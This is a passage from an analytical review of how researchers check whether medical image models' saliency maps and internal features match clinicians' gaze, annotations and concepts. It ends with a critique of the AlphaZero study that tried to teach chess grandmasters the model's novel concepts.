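*Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* (Duong, Johny and colleagues, 2024) found much less agreement between clinicians and a network. The researchers tracked the eyes of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians as they looked at 16 faces, ten of them of people with a genetic condition such as Down syndrome or Williams syndrome. Clinicians correctly judged whether a condition was present 85.6% of the time, and non-clinicians 76.9%. The network, which the researchers trained themselves, named the right condition, or none, for 13 of the 16 faces.

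The researchers made occlusion maps for nine of the affected faces, leaving out one that the network had badly misclassified. They trimmed each map to the same area as the average gaze map of the clinicians who had answered correctly. The average intersection over union (IoU) between the two was 0.15, and it fell to 0.10 when they counted only the most-viewed areas. The gaze maps of successful clinicians and successful non-clinicians had an IoU of 0.47, or 0.34 for the most-viewed areas.

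The gap is large, but the two comparisons differ in more than whether they involve the network. Both human maps come from the same eye tracker and average over many people, and people share habits when they look at faces, whatever question they are answering. The network's map was for one specific condition, whereas the researchers counted clinicians as successful if they noticed that some condition was present. Comparing one half of the successful clinicians with the other half would better estimate the highest score to expect.

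It would also help to know what score to expect by chance. If two unrelated masks each cover a share *a* of a picture, their IoU is about *a*/(2 − *a*). For masks that cover a quarter of the picture, that is 0.14, almost the same as the score between the network and the clinicians.

Duong and colleagues also found that clinicians who recognised a condition looked at different areas from those who missed it. This might mean looking in the right place matters. However, at most five clinicians were wrong on every affected face except one, and the average of where so few people looked will differ from the larger group's average partly by chance.

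### Comparing saliency with marked disease

Experts can also mark where the disease is. Unlike gaze data, these marks leave out places the experts only searched. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared saliency methods with radiologists at locating disease on chest X-rays. Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that the study tested seven methods on ten common conditions, and that all seven consistently did worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes, and Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

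Some of this gap could come from Grad-CAM instead of the network. Grad-CAM's map is only as detailed as the coarse grid of a late layer, so it can't trace a small or branching shape even if the network responds to exactly the right pixels. A network may also need only part of a lesion to recognise it. Poor overlap is therefore a reason to doubt a saliency map as an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the network relied on something irrelevant.

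Zhu, Noseworthy and Doyle (2026), in *Is our attention misplaced?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer to separate healthy from abnormal chest X-rays, and did the same with mammograms. They compared the networks' maps with areas that radiologists had marked. On X-rays, agreement was 88.1% for the convolutional network and 94.7% for the transformer. On mammograms, it was 94.9% and 97.0%, respectively.

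These percentages count every pixel on which the two masks agree, including those that neither marks. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, a radiologist marks 400, and a network's map marks 400 others. They agree on the remaining 9,200 pixels, so the score is 92%. A blank map would score 96%, or 100% on a healthy image where the radiologist marks nothing. High agreement may therefore show mainly that both masks are small.

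The measure also makes the two kinds of network hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues used occlusion for the convolutional networks and attention rollout for the transformers, and the method that marked fewer pixels would have had an advantage. On X-rays, the transformer had the higher agreement even though it detected only 61% of abnormal cases, compared with 79% for the convolutional network.

### Why the results disagree

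Much of the disagreement between these studies disappears once we look at what each one measured.

| Study | What the experts provided | What the network's map was for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | Gaze during a whole reading | All 14 labels combined | Level with another radiologist on one shuffled measure |
| Saporta and colleagues | The location of each condition | One condition at a time | Worse than radiologists |
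| Duong and colleagues | Gaze on a face | One genetic condition | IoU of 0.15 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Marked abnormal areas | Healthy or abnormal | 88% to 97% of pixels agree |

The same pair of masks could produce both of the last two results, even though those results look like opposites. Suppose an expert and a network each mark 600 pixels in a picture of 10,000, and 156 of those pixels are the same. Together they mark 1,044 pixels, so the IoU is 156/1,044, or 0.15. But they agree on the 156 pixels that both mark and the 8,956 that neither marks, which is 91% of the picture.

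*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports high overlap on a stricter measure, with a mean IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and lesions that radiologists had outlined. Lung tumours are a favourable case because the evidence is mostly in one place, and the radiologists' outlines show that place rather than everything they checked. When experts recognise a condition from the overall look of a face or the texture of a breast, there is no such outline to compare with the model's map.

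### Asking experts to judge the overlap by eye

In some studies, researchers show experts a heatmap and ask whether it looks right. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, recruited three pathologists who specialise in blood diseases and gave each 50 different images of single cells, along with the Grad-CAM heatmap and predicted cell type for each image. They asked the pathologists to imagine which regions they would focus on and estimate how much those regions overlapped with the heatmap. In 74.7% of cases, the pathologists chose the top category, an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7.

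This is much weaker evidence than a measured overlap. Two regions of equal size must share 82% of their area to have an IoU of 0.7, and people probably can't judge that for a region they are only imagining. The pathologists had also already seen the heatmap, which could have influenced what they imagined. Even though the study's three networks had learned from the same images, their maps had a measured IoU of only 0.71 with one another on average.

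People are also poor at knowing where they look. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, observers viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where someone else would have looked.

Mehmood and colleagues showed each image to only one pathologist, so they couldn't check whether pathologists agreed with each other. They accept that such ratings show that a heatmap is plausible, not that it reflects how the network decides. Plausible heatmaps can also be risky because they may not lower a pathologist's trust when the network is wrong. In 15 such cases, the heatmap lowered trust nine times and left it the same or raised it six times.

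The ratings look even better when researchers choose only correct predictions. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from correctly classified X-rays and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected area. In studies like these, experts could draw the relevant region before seeing any heatmap. Researchers could also mix in heatmaps from other images or untrained networks to see whether the experts rate those lower.

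### Do the maps depend on the network at all?

A saliency map might show something about the image and almost nothing about the network. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test for this. They illustrate the idea with a model that has only two inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A map based on gradients assigns the inputs the values *w*₁ and *w*₂, so if the weights change, the map changes. A map that stayed the same with different weights could not explain what this model had learned. For real networks, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, so it could learn nothing true about the categories.

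According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods failed, including guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines this with Grad-CAM. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that only two of the methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced similar heatmaps whether the network had learned from real labels or random ones. In some cases, numerical measures detected a difference that was hard to see, so a clinician who inspects a heatmap by eye could easily miss that it has little to do with training.

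*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains a single digit on an empty background, a map can highlight little except the digit's strokes, whatever the network's weights. The study therefore used pictures that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the correct object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. Ordinary backpropagation also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

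This reply shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the network, but it doesn't show that the method's maps are safe to use on X-rays. X-rays may be more like the single-digit images than the pictures with two objects, since the same large structures dominate every X-ray. A map can also pass the test by changing with the network's weights and still highlight the wrong things, and as the reply points out, nobody knows what the correct map is.

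The same test would improve comparisons with gaze. A researcher could randomise the network's weights, make new saliency maps and measure how well they match where radiologists look. If the match hardly drops, it came from the image or the saliency method and isn't evidence of what the network learned. A large drop would link the match to training, but the researcher would still need to hide the highlighted area to test whether the network's diagnosis depends on it.

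### Models trained on gaze

Some researchers use gaze to train models. GazeX, which Lee, Jing and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, is a model with 2 billion parameters that writes reports on chest X-rays and answers questions about them. Its training used recordings of five radiologists:

1. For each finding that a radiologist mentioned, the researchers took the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds and grouped them into clusters.
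2. The model learned to predict the position and extent of the clusters from the description of the finding.
3. It also learned from videos that showed the clusters in order, and practised putting shuffled videos back in order.

The researchers trained GazeX on 2,442 recordings and kept 590 for testing. On the test recordings, its gaze maps had an average similarity of 0.872 to the radiologists' maps, compared with more than 0.90 between radiologists. Its predicted gaze positions correlated with the real ones at about 0.63 both horizontally and vertically. The correlations for a general-purpose model trained only on boxes around the gaze clusters were 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically.

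This agreement is good evidence that the training worked. It can't serve as an external check on the model's concepts, because the gaze data helped to create the behaviour being checked. Testing on held-out recordings shows that GazeX didn't simply memorise the training recordings, but all the recordings came from the same five people. Some X-rays were read by several radiologists, and since the researchers divided most of the data by recording, the same X-ray could appear in both training and testing. People's similarity judgements also can't serve as an external check on networks trained on them.

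Centre bias makes GazeX's similarity score of 0.872 harder to interpret. The recordings come from the same collection that Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues used. They found that one radiologist's gaze correlated almost as well with the average gaze map over all X-rays as with other radiologists' gaze on the same X-ray. Comparing 0.872 with the score for that average map would show how much of GazeX's similarity is specific to the patient.

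GazeX's gaze positions also may not show how it reaches a diagnosis, because the model generates them as an output, just as it generates the words of a report. It could learn to predict where a radiologist would look while basing its diagnosis on another part of the image. Researchers could test this by hiding the predicted area and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

Gaze data still seems useful for training. When Lee, Jing and colleagues removed any of the three gaze-based parts of the training, the model became less accurate at identifying findings. To test whether the model also learned radiologists' concepts, researchers would need a different kind of human data, such as which cases radiologists confuse, preferably from people at another hospital.

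### When AI changes how experts look

Gaze data can also lose its independence if using AI changes how clinicians look at images. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues had six trainee radiologists and six experts read 50 chest X-rays before, during and after using an AI system that marked suspicious areas and gave confidence scores. They divided each X-ray into a grid of 49 squares and measured how much the order in which a person looked at them varied.

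The trainees' viewing became much less systematic with the AI and stayed less systematic after they stopped using it. The experts' viewing did not change significantly. With only six experts, a modest change could have gone undetected, although the effect of AI differed significantly between the two groups.

A clinician who has worked with an AI system may have learned where to look in an image partly from that system. If the clinician's gaze then matches the system's saliency maps, the match may exist because the system influenced the clinician. Recording gaze before clinicians use any such system would avoid this problem, but that will get harder as these tools spread.

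## Do features inside medical models match clinical concepts?

A saliency map that highlights a mole doesn't show whether a network responded to the mole's colour, border or hair. To find out, researchers have to study what the network's activations represent. They can choose a clinical concept and test whether the network is sensitive to it, or extract features and then work out what each one means.

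### Testing a concept that doctors choose

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector. A researcher collects images that show a concept, such as one kind of damage to the retina, and random images for comparison, then trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector, *v*, has length one and points at right angles to the probe's boundary, towards the side with the concept images.

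The next step tests whether the network's output depends on that direction. If *a* is the layer's activations for an image and *h* is the network's raw score for a diagnosis, then

sensitivity = [*h*(*a* + *εv*) − *h*(*a*)] / *ε*, for a very small *ε*

Suppose the layer has two units and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). For one image, the score rises at a rate of 2 as the first unit increases and falls at a rate of 1 as the second increases. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so moving towards the concept makes the diagnosis more likely. The researcher repeats this for every image with that diagnosis:

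TCAV score = images with positive sensitivity / all images with the diagnosis

In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), even a random set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues retrain the probe, typically 500 times, with different random images. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. The score doesn't measure the size of each effect, so a concept that only slightly raises the model's output for a diagnosis in every image still gets the maximum score of 1.

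Researchers tested TCAV on four networks trained on captioned pictures, some with unreliable captions. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores tracked this measure closely. Fifty people who saw saliency maps for two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

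Kim and colleagues then tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). At level 4, the scores were high for signs doctors use and low for one they don't. At level 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels, as doctors would expect, but also for a sign labelled HMA, which is more typical of level 2. The network often graded level 1 cases as level 2, and the one doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight at level 1.

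The mismatch is a useful warning, but it doesn't explain the error by itself. A high score here means that more HMA raises the network's score for level 1, which alone would make the network choose level 1 more often. The mismatch can explain the error only if HMA raises the score for level 2 more than the score for level 1.

### Naming features after finding them

Concept activation vectors can test only concepts that somebody has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit, but they produce thousands of features that then need names. In 2025 and 2026, several groups used other AI models to name them.

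*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) studies MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) studies MedCLIP, which learned to match chest X-rays with reports. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) uses CT and MRI scans to compare BiomedParse, a medical model, with DINOv3, a general-purpose one. The table also includes MedGemma, a medical model that reads both images and text.

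In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) instead took the names for features from pathologists. They studied prostate cancer, which pathologists grade by the shapes of its glands. They trained an autoencoder on biopsies, then trained it further so that some of its features would predict where pathologists had outlined six types of structure.

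| Study | Source of the names | Check on the names | Features tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text alone | A language model, on new examples | 16,299 | 288 (1.8%) had an F1 score above 0.75 |
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedGemma, from images | MedGemma | Up to 8,192 | 21 different descriptions were over 70% accurate |
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma, from images and scan details | A separate run of MedGemma | The 100 most coherent in each model | 83 (DINOv3) and 70 (BiomedParse) ranked first of five |
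| Zafeiriou and colleagues | Pathologists' outlines, through training | Pathologists' outlines of other samples | 69, with 89 names between them | 64 names (72%) were the feature's best match |

These pass rates depend mostly on how the researchers chose the features and what they counted as a pass. Wesp and colleagues found about 3,600 features in each model for which the images that activated the feature most strongly shared more organs than chance would predict, but they tested only the top 100. Bouzid and colleagues tested nearly every feature, so their 1.8% pass rate is a better guide to how often this kind of labelling works.

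### When a model marks its own labels

In the MAIRA-2 study, a language model wrote a description of each feature from 50 examples. A language model then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in 200 other examples, about half of which activated it. Bouzid and colleagues treat an F1 score of 0.5 as chance, and 46% of features scored below that. But a description vague enough to fit every example would have 100% recall and about 50% precision, for an F1 score of about 0.67. Scores somewhat above 0.5 may therefore be weak evidence that a description is accurate. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so vague descriptions were a problem. For instance, 17 features shared the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings".

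Bouzid and colleagues also gave the labelling model only text, not the X-rays, because they doubted that general-purpose models could read the images. Their autoencoder learned from an average of about 219 tokens per patient study, at most three of which represented an image. A feature labelled "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) might therefore respond to the words in a report, whether or not the model detects fluid in the image. The text tokens can carry information from the image, so the label could still be right, but this test can't confirm it.

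In the other two studies, MedGemma saw the images. Renzulli and colleagues gave it the X-rays that most activated a feature, asked what concept they shared, and then asked it to pick out X-rays that matched that concept from a mixed set. As a control, they shuffled the descriptions between features. Fewer features then reached high accuracy, although the overall spread of scores looked similar.

They also found only two descriptions scoring above 70% for MedCLIP's original units, compared with 21 for the autoencoder. But the autoencoder had 16 times as many units, so the rates were similar. They were 0.4% (2 of 512) for the original units and 0.3% (21 of 8,192) for the autoencoder, or 0.4% without the 30% of its features that never activated. The autoencoder probably still helped, since the count of 21 leaves out repeated descriptions and a plot of all the scores favours it, but its advantage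 is much smaller than the raw counts suggest.

Wesp and colleagues set an easier test. MedGemma described each feature from five images, and a separate run, given the same images, ranked that description against four written for other features. Guessing would put the right one first 20% of the time. But if all five images show a liver on CT, "liver on CT" will rank above "knee on MRI" whether the feature responds to the liver, the angle of the slice or the type of scanner. New images and descriptions of similar features would make the test harder. The scans also covered only normal anatomy, so the results don't show whether either model has features for disease.

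### What clinicians add

A radiologist could catch descriptions that misread the X-rays, a mistake MedGemma might make in both of its roles. Renzulli et al. and Wesp et al. both say expert evaluation is still needed. But having a radiologist repeat MedGemma's test would not be enough.

Suppose a feature responds to chest tubes, but MedGemma labels it "pneumothorax". In an invented test set of 200 X-rays, the feature is active on 100, all of which show a tube and 80 of which also show a pneumothorax. Of the 100 where it is inactive, five show an untreated pneumothorax. A radiologist who identified every pneumothorax correctly would agree with the feature on 80 + 95 = 175 X-rays, or 87.5%, so the wrong label would easily pass the test.

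The radiologist can help more by choosing the cases. She knows that a patient has a pneumothorax but no chest tube before treatment, and may have a tube but no pneumothorax once the lung has re-expanded. X-rays from those two moments would show whether the feature responds to the pneumothorax or the tube.

Experts can also write down the right answers before anyone runs the method, so that nobody can adjust the answers to fit its explanations. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) introduced a benchmark of seven tasks for which pathologists had prepared reference descriptions. Explanations that credited only a few concepts recovered a substantial part of what the pathologists had described, while those that spread credit over many concepts did no better than a random baseline.

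Zafeiriou and colleagues' features match pathologists' outlines partly because the researchers trained them to, so the match, like that of GazeX's gaze predictions, is weak evidence of which concepts the original model had learned. However, the features' names still fit new data. On biopsies from another hospital, the features for cribriform glands, which look like a sieve, ranked a patch with such glands above one without them about 85% of the time. This estimate is uncertain (72% to 98%) because the test included only 31 slides.

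### Do the models use these features?

Bouzid and colleagues tested whether their best-labelled features affected MAIRA-2's reports by adding a feature's direction to the activations while the model wrote. A language model then judged whether each report had changed as the label predicted. For the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed as intended without changing in other ways. Strengthening a feature labelled as notifying someone by telephone made the model add a pneumothorax to one patient's report. That label had an F1 score of 0.86 for predicting when the feature was active, so a label can do this well and still be a poor guide to what the feature does. The intervention may also have been too crude, since it changed the activations at every token at once.

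Zafeiriou and colleagues got much clearer results by removing features. They had trained a grading network to use all 2,048 autoencoder features to assign areas of tissue to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, which run from least to most aggressive. Removing the named features for pattern 3 eliminated 97.6% of the network's pattern 3 assignments. The figures for patterns 4 and 5 were 48.7% and 89.9%. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features for each pattern, and none reduced the assignments by more than 15%.

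The random sets had the same number of features and were active equally often, but they may have been active mostly outside tumours. Sets that were equally active inside tumours would be a fairer comparison. The names given to features within a pattern are also less certain than the overall result. Removing the five features for comedonecrosis, dead tissue in the middle of a tumour gland, eliminated 65% of pattern 5 calls, but only one of the five matched comedonecrosis better than it matched any other structure. The network relies on these features to identify pattern 5, but perhaps not because they detect dead tissue.

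### Dermatologists and generated images

Clinicians can also examine a model without a list of features. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues asked two dermatologists to describe what changed a classifier's answer. The study covered five classifiers that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps.

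For each classifier, the researchers trained a generative model to make two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one as malignant. Training discouraged changes that didn't affect the classifier's output. The dermatologists worked separately and did not know which version was which. They said which looked more like melanoma, then described every difference they noticed in their own words. Across thousands of images, they found that both medically sound and medically doubtful features influenced the classifiers.

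| What changed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical view |
|---|---|---|
| Darker pigment in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | A recognised sign of melanoma |
| Blue-white veil over the lesion | Towards malignant, mostly in one classifier | A specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | May reflect age or sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
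| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in close-ups taken through a dermatoscope | Doubtful, though it may show where on the body the lesion is |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varied between classifiers | Probably lighting or colour balance |

DeGrave and colleagues could test the influence of colour directly because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Pinker images made one classifier, DeepDerm, less likely to predict melanoma and another, Scanoma, more likely to predict it, as the dermatologists' descriptions had implied. This is good evidence for the method, but it confirms only one of the influences, because they had no reliable way to edit most of the others separately.

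How often the dermatologists mentioned a change is also a poor measure of its importance, because both could miss a subtle change that had a large effect on a classifier. In ordinary photographs, they often noted darker surrounding skin in the malignant versions, but they couldn't tell whether this reflected a darker skin tone or poorer lighting. Either could make a classifier less reliable for people with dark skin.

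Agreement with the dermatologists didn't guarantee accuracy. Scanoma's judgments about which version looked more malignant matched theirs most often, but other classifiers diagnosed real images better. None of the five performed satisfactorily on a set of photographs not used in their training.

### Familiar concepts as shortcuts

A shortcut is a property that correlates with the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), co-author Roxana Daneshjou explains that a classifier could learn to associate hair with melanoma if many of the melanomas in its training images happened to be on hairy skin. If hair happened to be more common in the benign images, the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign that a lesion is benign.

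A shortcut is harder to spot when its label sounds clinical than when it names something like hair, which dermatologists don't use to diagnose melanoma. The description of one of the 21 features in *MedSAE* combines a severe pneumothorax, air under the skin, and "multiple lines/tubes in place". A radiologist would find this plausible because all three can occur together in a sick patient. But if the feature responds mainly to the tubes, a network that relies on it will miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need the diagnosis.

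Removing the feature wouldn't show whether it tracks a real sign or a shortcut, because a network can depend just as heavily on either. Editing the X-ray would be more informative, as would testing the network at a hospital that takes its X-rays before treatment.

| What the diagnosis depends on | Erase the tube, keep the collapsed lung | Expand the lung, keep the tube | X-rays taken before treatment |
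|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | Still pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Accurate |
| Tube | No pneumothorax | Still pneumothorax | Misses most cases |
| Either one | Still pneumothorax | Still pneumothorax | Accurate |

The last row shows why one test isn't enough. A network that accepts either clue would do well on untreated patients but give false alarms for treated ones.

The edited images need checking too. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, ophthalmologists judged whether edited images of the retina looked realistic. This helps rule out obvious artefacts, but a realistic edit can still change two things at once. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* reports that three other classifiers responded to its edited tissue images in the intended direction. But all three were trained on the same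 collection of bowel cancer images, so they could share a shortcut.

Testing at another hospital works only if the suspected link differs there. If both hospitals usually take X-rays after inserting the tube, a network that detects tubes will seem accurate at both. A drop in accuracy can also have other causes, such as a different scanner. *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) found weaknesses of this kind in all 20 pathology models it tested.

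Zafeiriou and colleagues compared images of the same biopsies from three scanners. Agreement with two pathologists, where 1 is perfect, was 0.80 and 0.75 on one scanner but 0.66 and 0.63 on another. The tissue was the same, so the difference must have come from the images.

Features that seem to represent tissue can also reflect scanner effects. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) looked for autoencoder features that revealed which of two scanning set-ups had produced a prostate image. Many of these features responded to the same areas of tissue in both versions of the image, but with different strengths. A pathologist who saw only the examples with the strongest responses might reasonably have given these features anatomical names.

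Witte and colleagues then removed such features before training a classifier to predict whether the cancer would return. The average score rose only from 61.4 to 62.2, where 50 is chance, on four kinds of tissue preparation or scanning that the classifier had not seen. For thinner tissue slices, the score fell from 60.5 to 58.6. The average gain required removing 3,500 of the 3,840 features. Removing 3,500 features at random would show whether that gain came from losing scanner information or from using a simpler classifier.

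## What if a model has a concept that no expert has?

A feature that matches no expert's concept may be an artefact, like the features that respond to a hospital's scanner, or it may be a real concept that people don't have. A researcher who accepted only features that match experts' concepts would reject both.

The best-known hint that such concepts exist comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, treat the move as an example of knowledge that only the machine had. They searched AlphaZero for such concepts in chess and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players.

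### Extracting a concept without a label

AlphaZero chooses a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that the preferred line contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, or avoids something bad, such as losing a piece. They represent the concept as a direction *v* in one layer. The weighted sum *v*·*z*, where *z* is the layer's activations, measures how much of the concept a position contains. To find *v*, they solve this problem:

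minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … subject to *v*·*z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every *t* and *j*

Here *z*⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ,ⱼ for the activations at the same step of a worse line that branches off at step *j*. For a concept that the preferred line avoids, they reverse the inequality. They want a concept to be one compact unit of knowledge, so they minimise the sum, which pushes most of the weights to zero. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

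Suppose a layer has two units. Their activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the preferred line, and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along a rejected one. A vector of zeros satisfies the constraint as written, so a working version must require a minimum gap. If the gap is 1, the solution is *v* = (0.5, 0), which gives 1.5 for the preferred line and 0.5 for the rejected one at the first step, then 2 and 1 at the second.

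AlphaZero's layers have up to 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer constraints, so some direction will almost always satisfy them, perhaps by accident. Schut and colleagues first checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the results for layer 19. The constraints held on 99% of test cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for themes from the Strategic Test Suite and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the vector for a strategic theme also helped it solve puzzles on that theme, so vectors found this way can affect its moves.

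### Teachability and novelty

To find new concepts, Schut and colleagues used positions from AlphaZero's own games where two versions of the model, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. This produced many candidate vectors, which they put through two filters.

The first filter tests whether a concept is teachable to another network:

1. They collect prototypes, which are positions where the constraints for *v* hold, and divide them at random into training and test sets.
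2. As the student, they take the latest checkpoint from AlphaZero's training that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20% of the best moves in these positions.
3. They train the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on the training prototypes.
4. They measure how often the two agree on the test prototypes.

Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less than those trained on prototypes. In 50 passes through a small training set, the students trained on prototypes reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach through self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

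The students also learned more from prototypes than from random positions when they were tested on random positions. Some of the benefit was therefore general, perhaps because the prototypes were more instructive. Training a student on one concept and testing it on another would show how much of the improvement was specific to the concept.

The second filter tests novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and found the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild *v* from each set of directions:

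novelty = squared error using human-game directions − squared error using AlphaZero-game directions

If *v* is (3, 4), the direction (1, 0) can rebuild only the 3, which leaves an error of 4² = 16. The direction (0, 1) can rebuild only the 4, which leaves an error of 3² = 9. If the first direction came from human games and the second from AlphaZero's, the novelty score would be 16 − 9 = 7. A concept passed only if its score was positive for every number of directions tested. This filter removed another 27.1%, so about 18 in every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

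This filter may partly measure where the vectors came from. All the candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so directions from those games would probably rebuild them better than directions from human games, even when the concept is familiar. Extracting a known concept, such as king safety, from AlphaZero's games would test this. If the known concept also passed, the filter would be a poor test of novelty. An idea can also be rare in human games because players know it but consider it too risky.

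### Four grandmasters

The earlier version of the paper thanks the four players by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts, and different players got different ones. The study had three phases:

1. The player tried to solve four puzzles per concept. A puzzle was a prototype, and the correct answer was AlphaZero's move.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again with the lines AlphaZero had calculated.
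3. The player tried to solve new puzzles on the same concepts, normally four for each.

The puzzles were split at random between the first and third phases. Nobody told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. Each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, counting the repeats in the second phase.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
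| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying a concept and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles for that concept, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop elsewhere to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the Black king's position enough that White could later give up the queen and still stand better. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, but Schut and colleagues think its use here was new.

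They conclude that the players may have learned most of the concepts, and call the study a proof of concept because the sample was small. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim later described the same concepts as "successfully taught", which is a stronger claim than the original.

### What did the players learn?

All four players improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to get better or worse. Schut and colleagues also analysed the 13 concepts separately. Scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. They give a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small, because whole-number gains that fit these results would have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be statistically significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.02 at best, but that calculation treats the results for the 13 concepts as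 independent when they came from only four people.

The bigger problem is that the study had no control group for the grandmasters, although it had one for the student networks. The grandmasters could have improved simply by practising on a dozen difficult puzzles. Seeing the answers could also have taught them that the natural move is often wrong in this set, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that elite players already look for surprising moves and are harder to influence in this way. That is reasonable, but even elite players don't normally know that someone has chosen a position to illustrate one of AlphaZero's ideas.

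A better study could teach each player some of the concepts and test the player on all of them before and after. It could also include positions where the natural move is best. The table shows what we'd expect to happen to each player's scores.

| What the player learned | Concepts taught | Concepts not taught | Natural move is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's concept | Rise | Little change | Little change |
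| To distrust natural moves | Rise | Rise | Fall |
| General puzzle-solving skill | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| A familiar idea that often accompanies the concept | Rise | Little change | Little change |

The first and last rows look the same because players only have to give a move. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in the first phase but missed the queen move that completed the plan, so a player can earn the point without seeing the whole idea. Players can also learn something without earning the point. In the third phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

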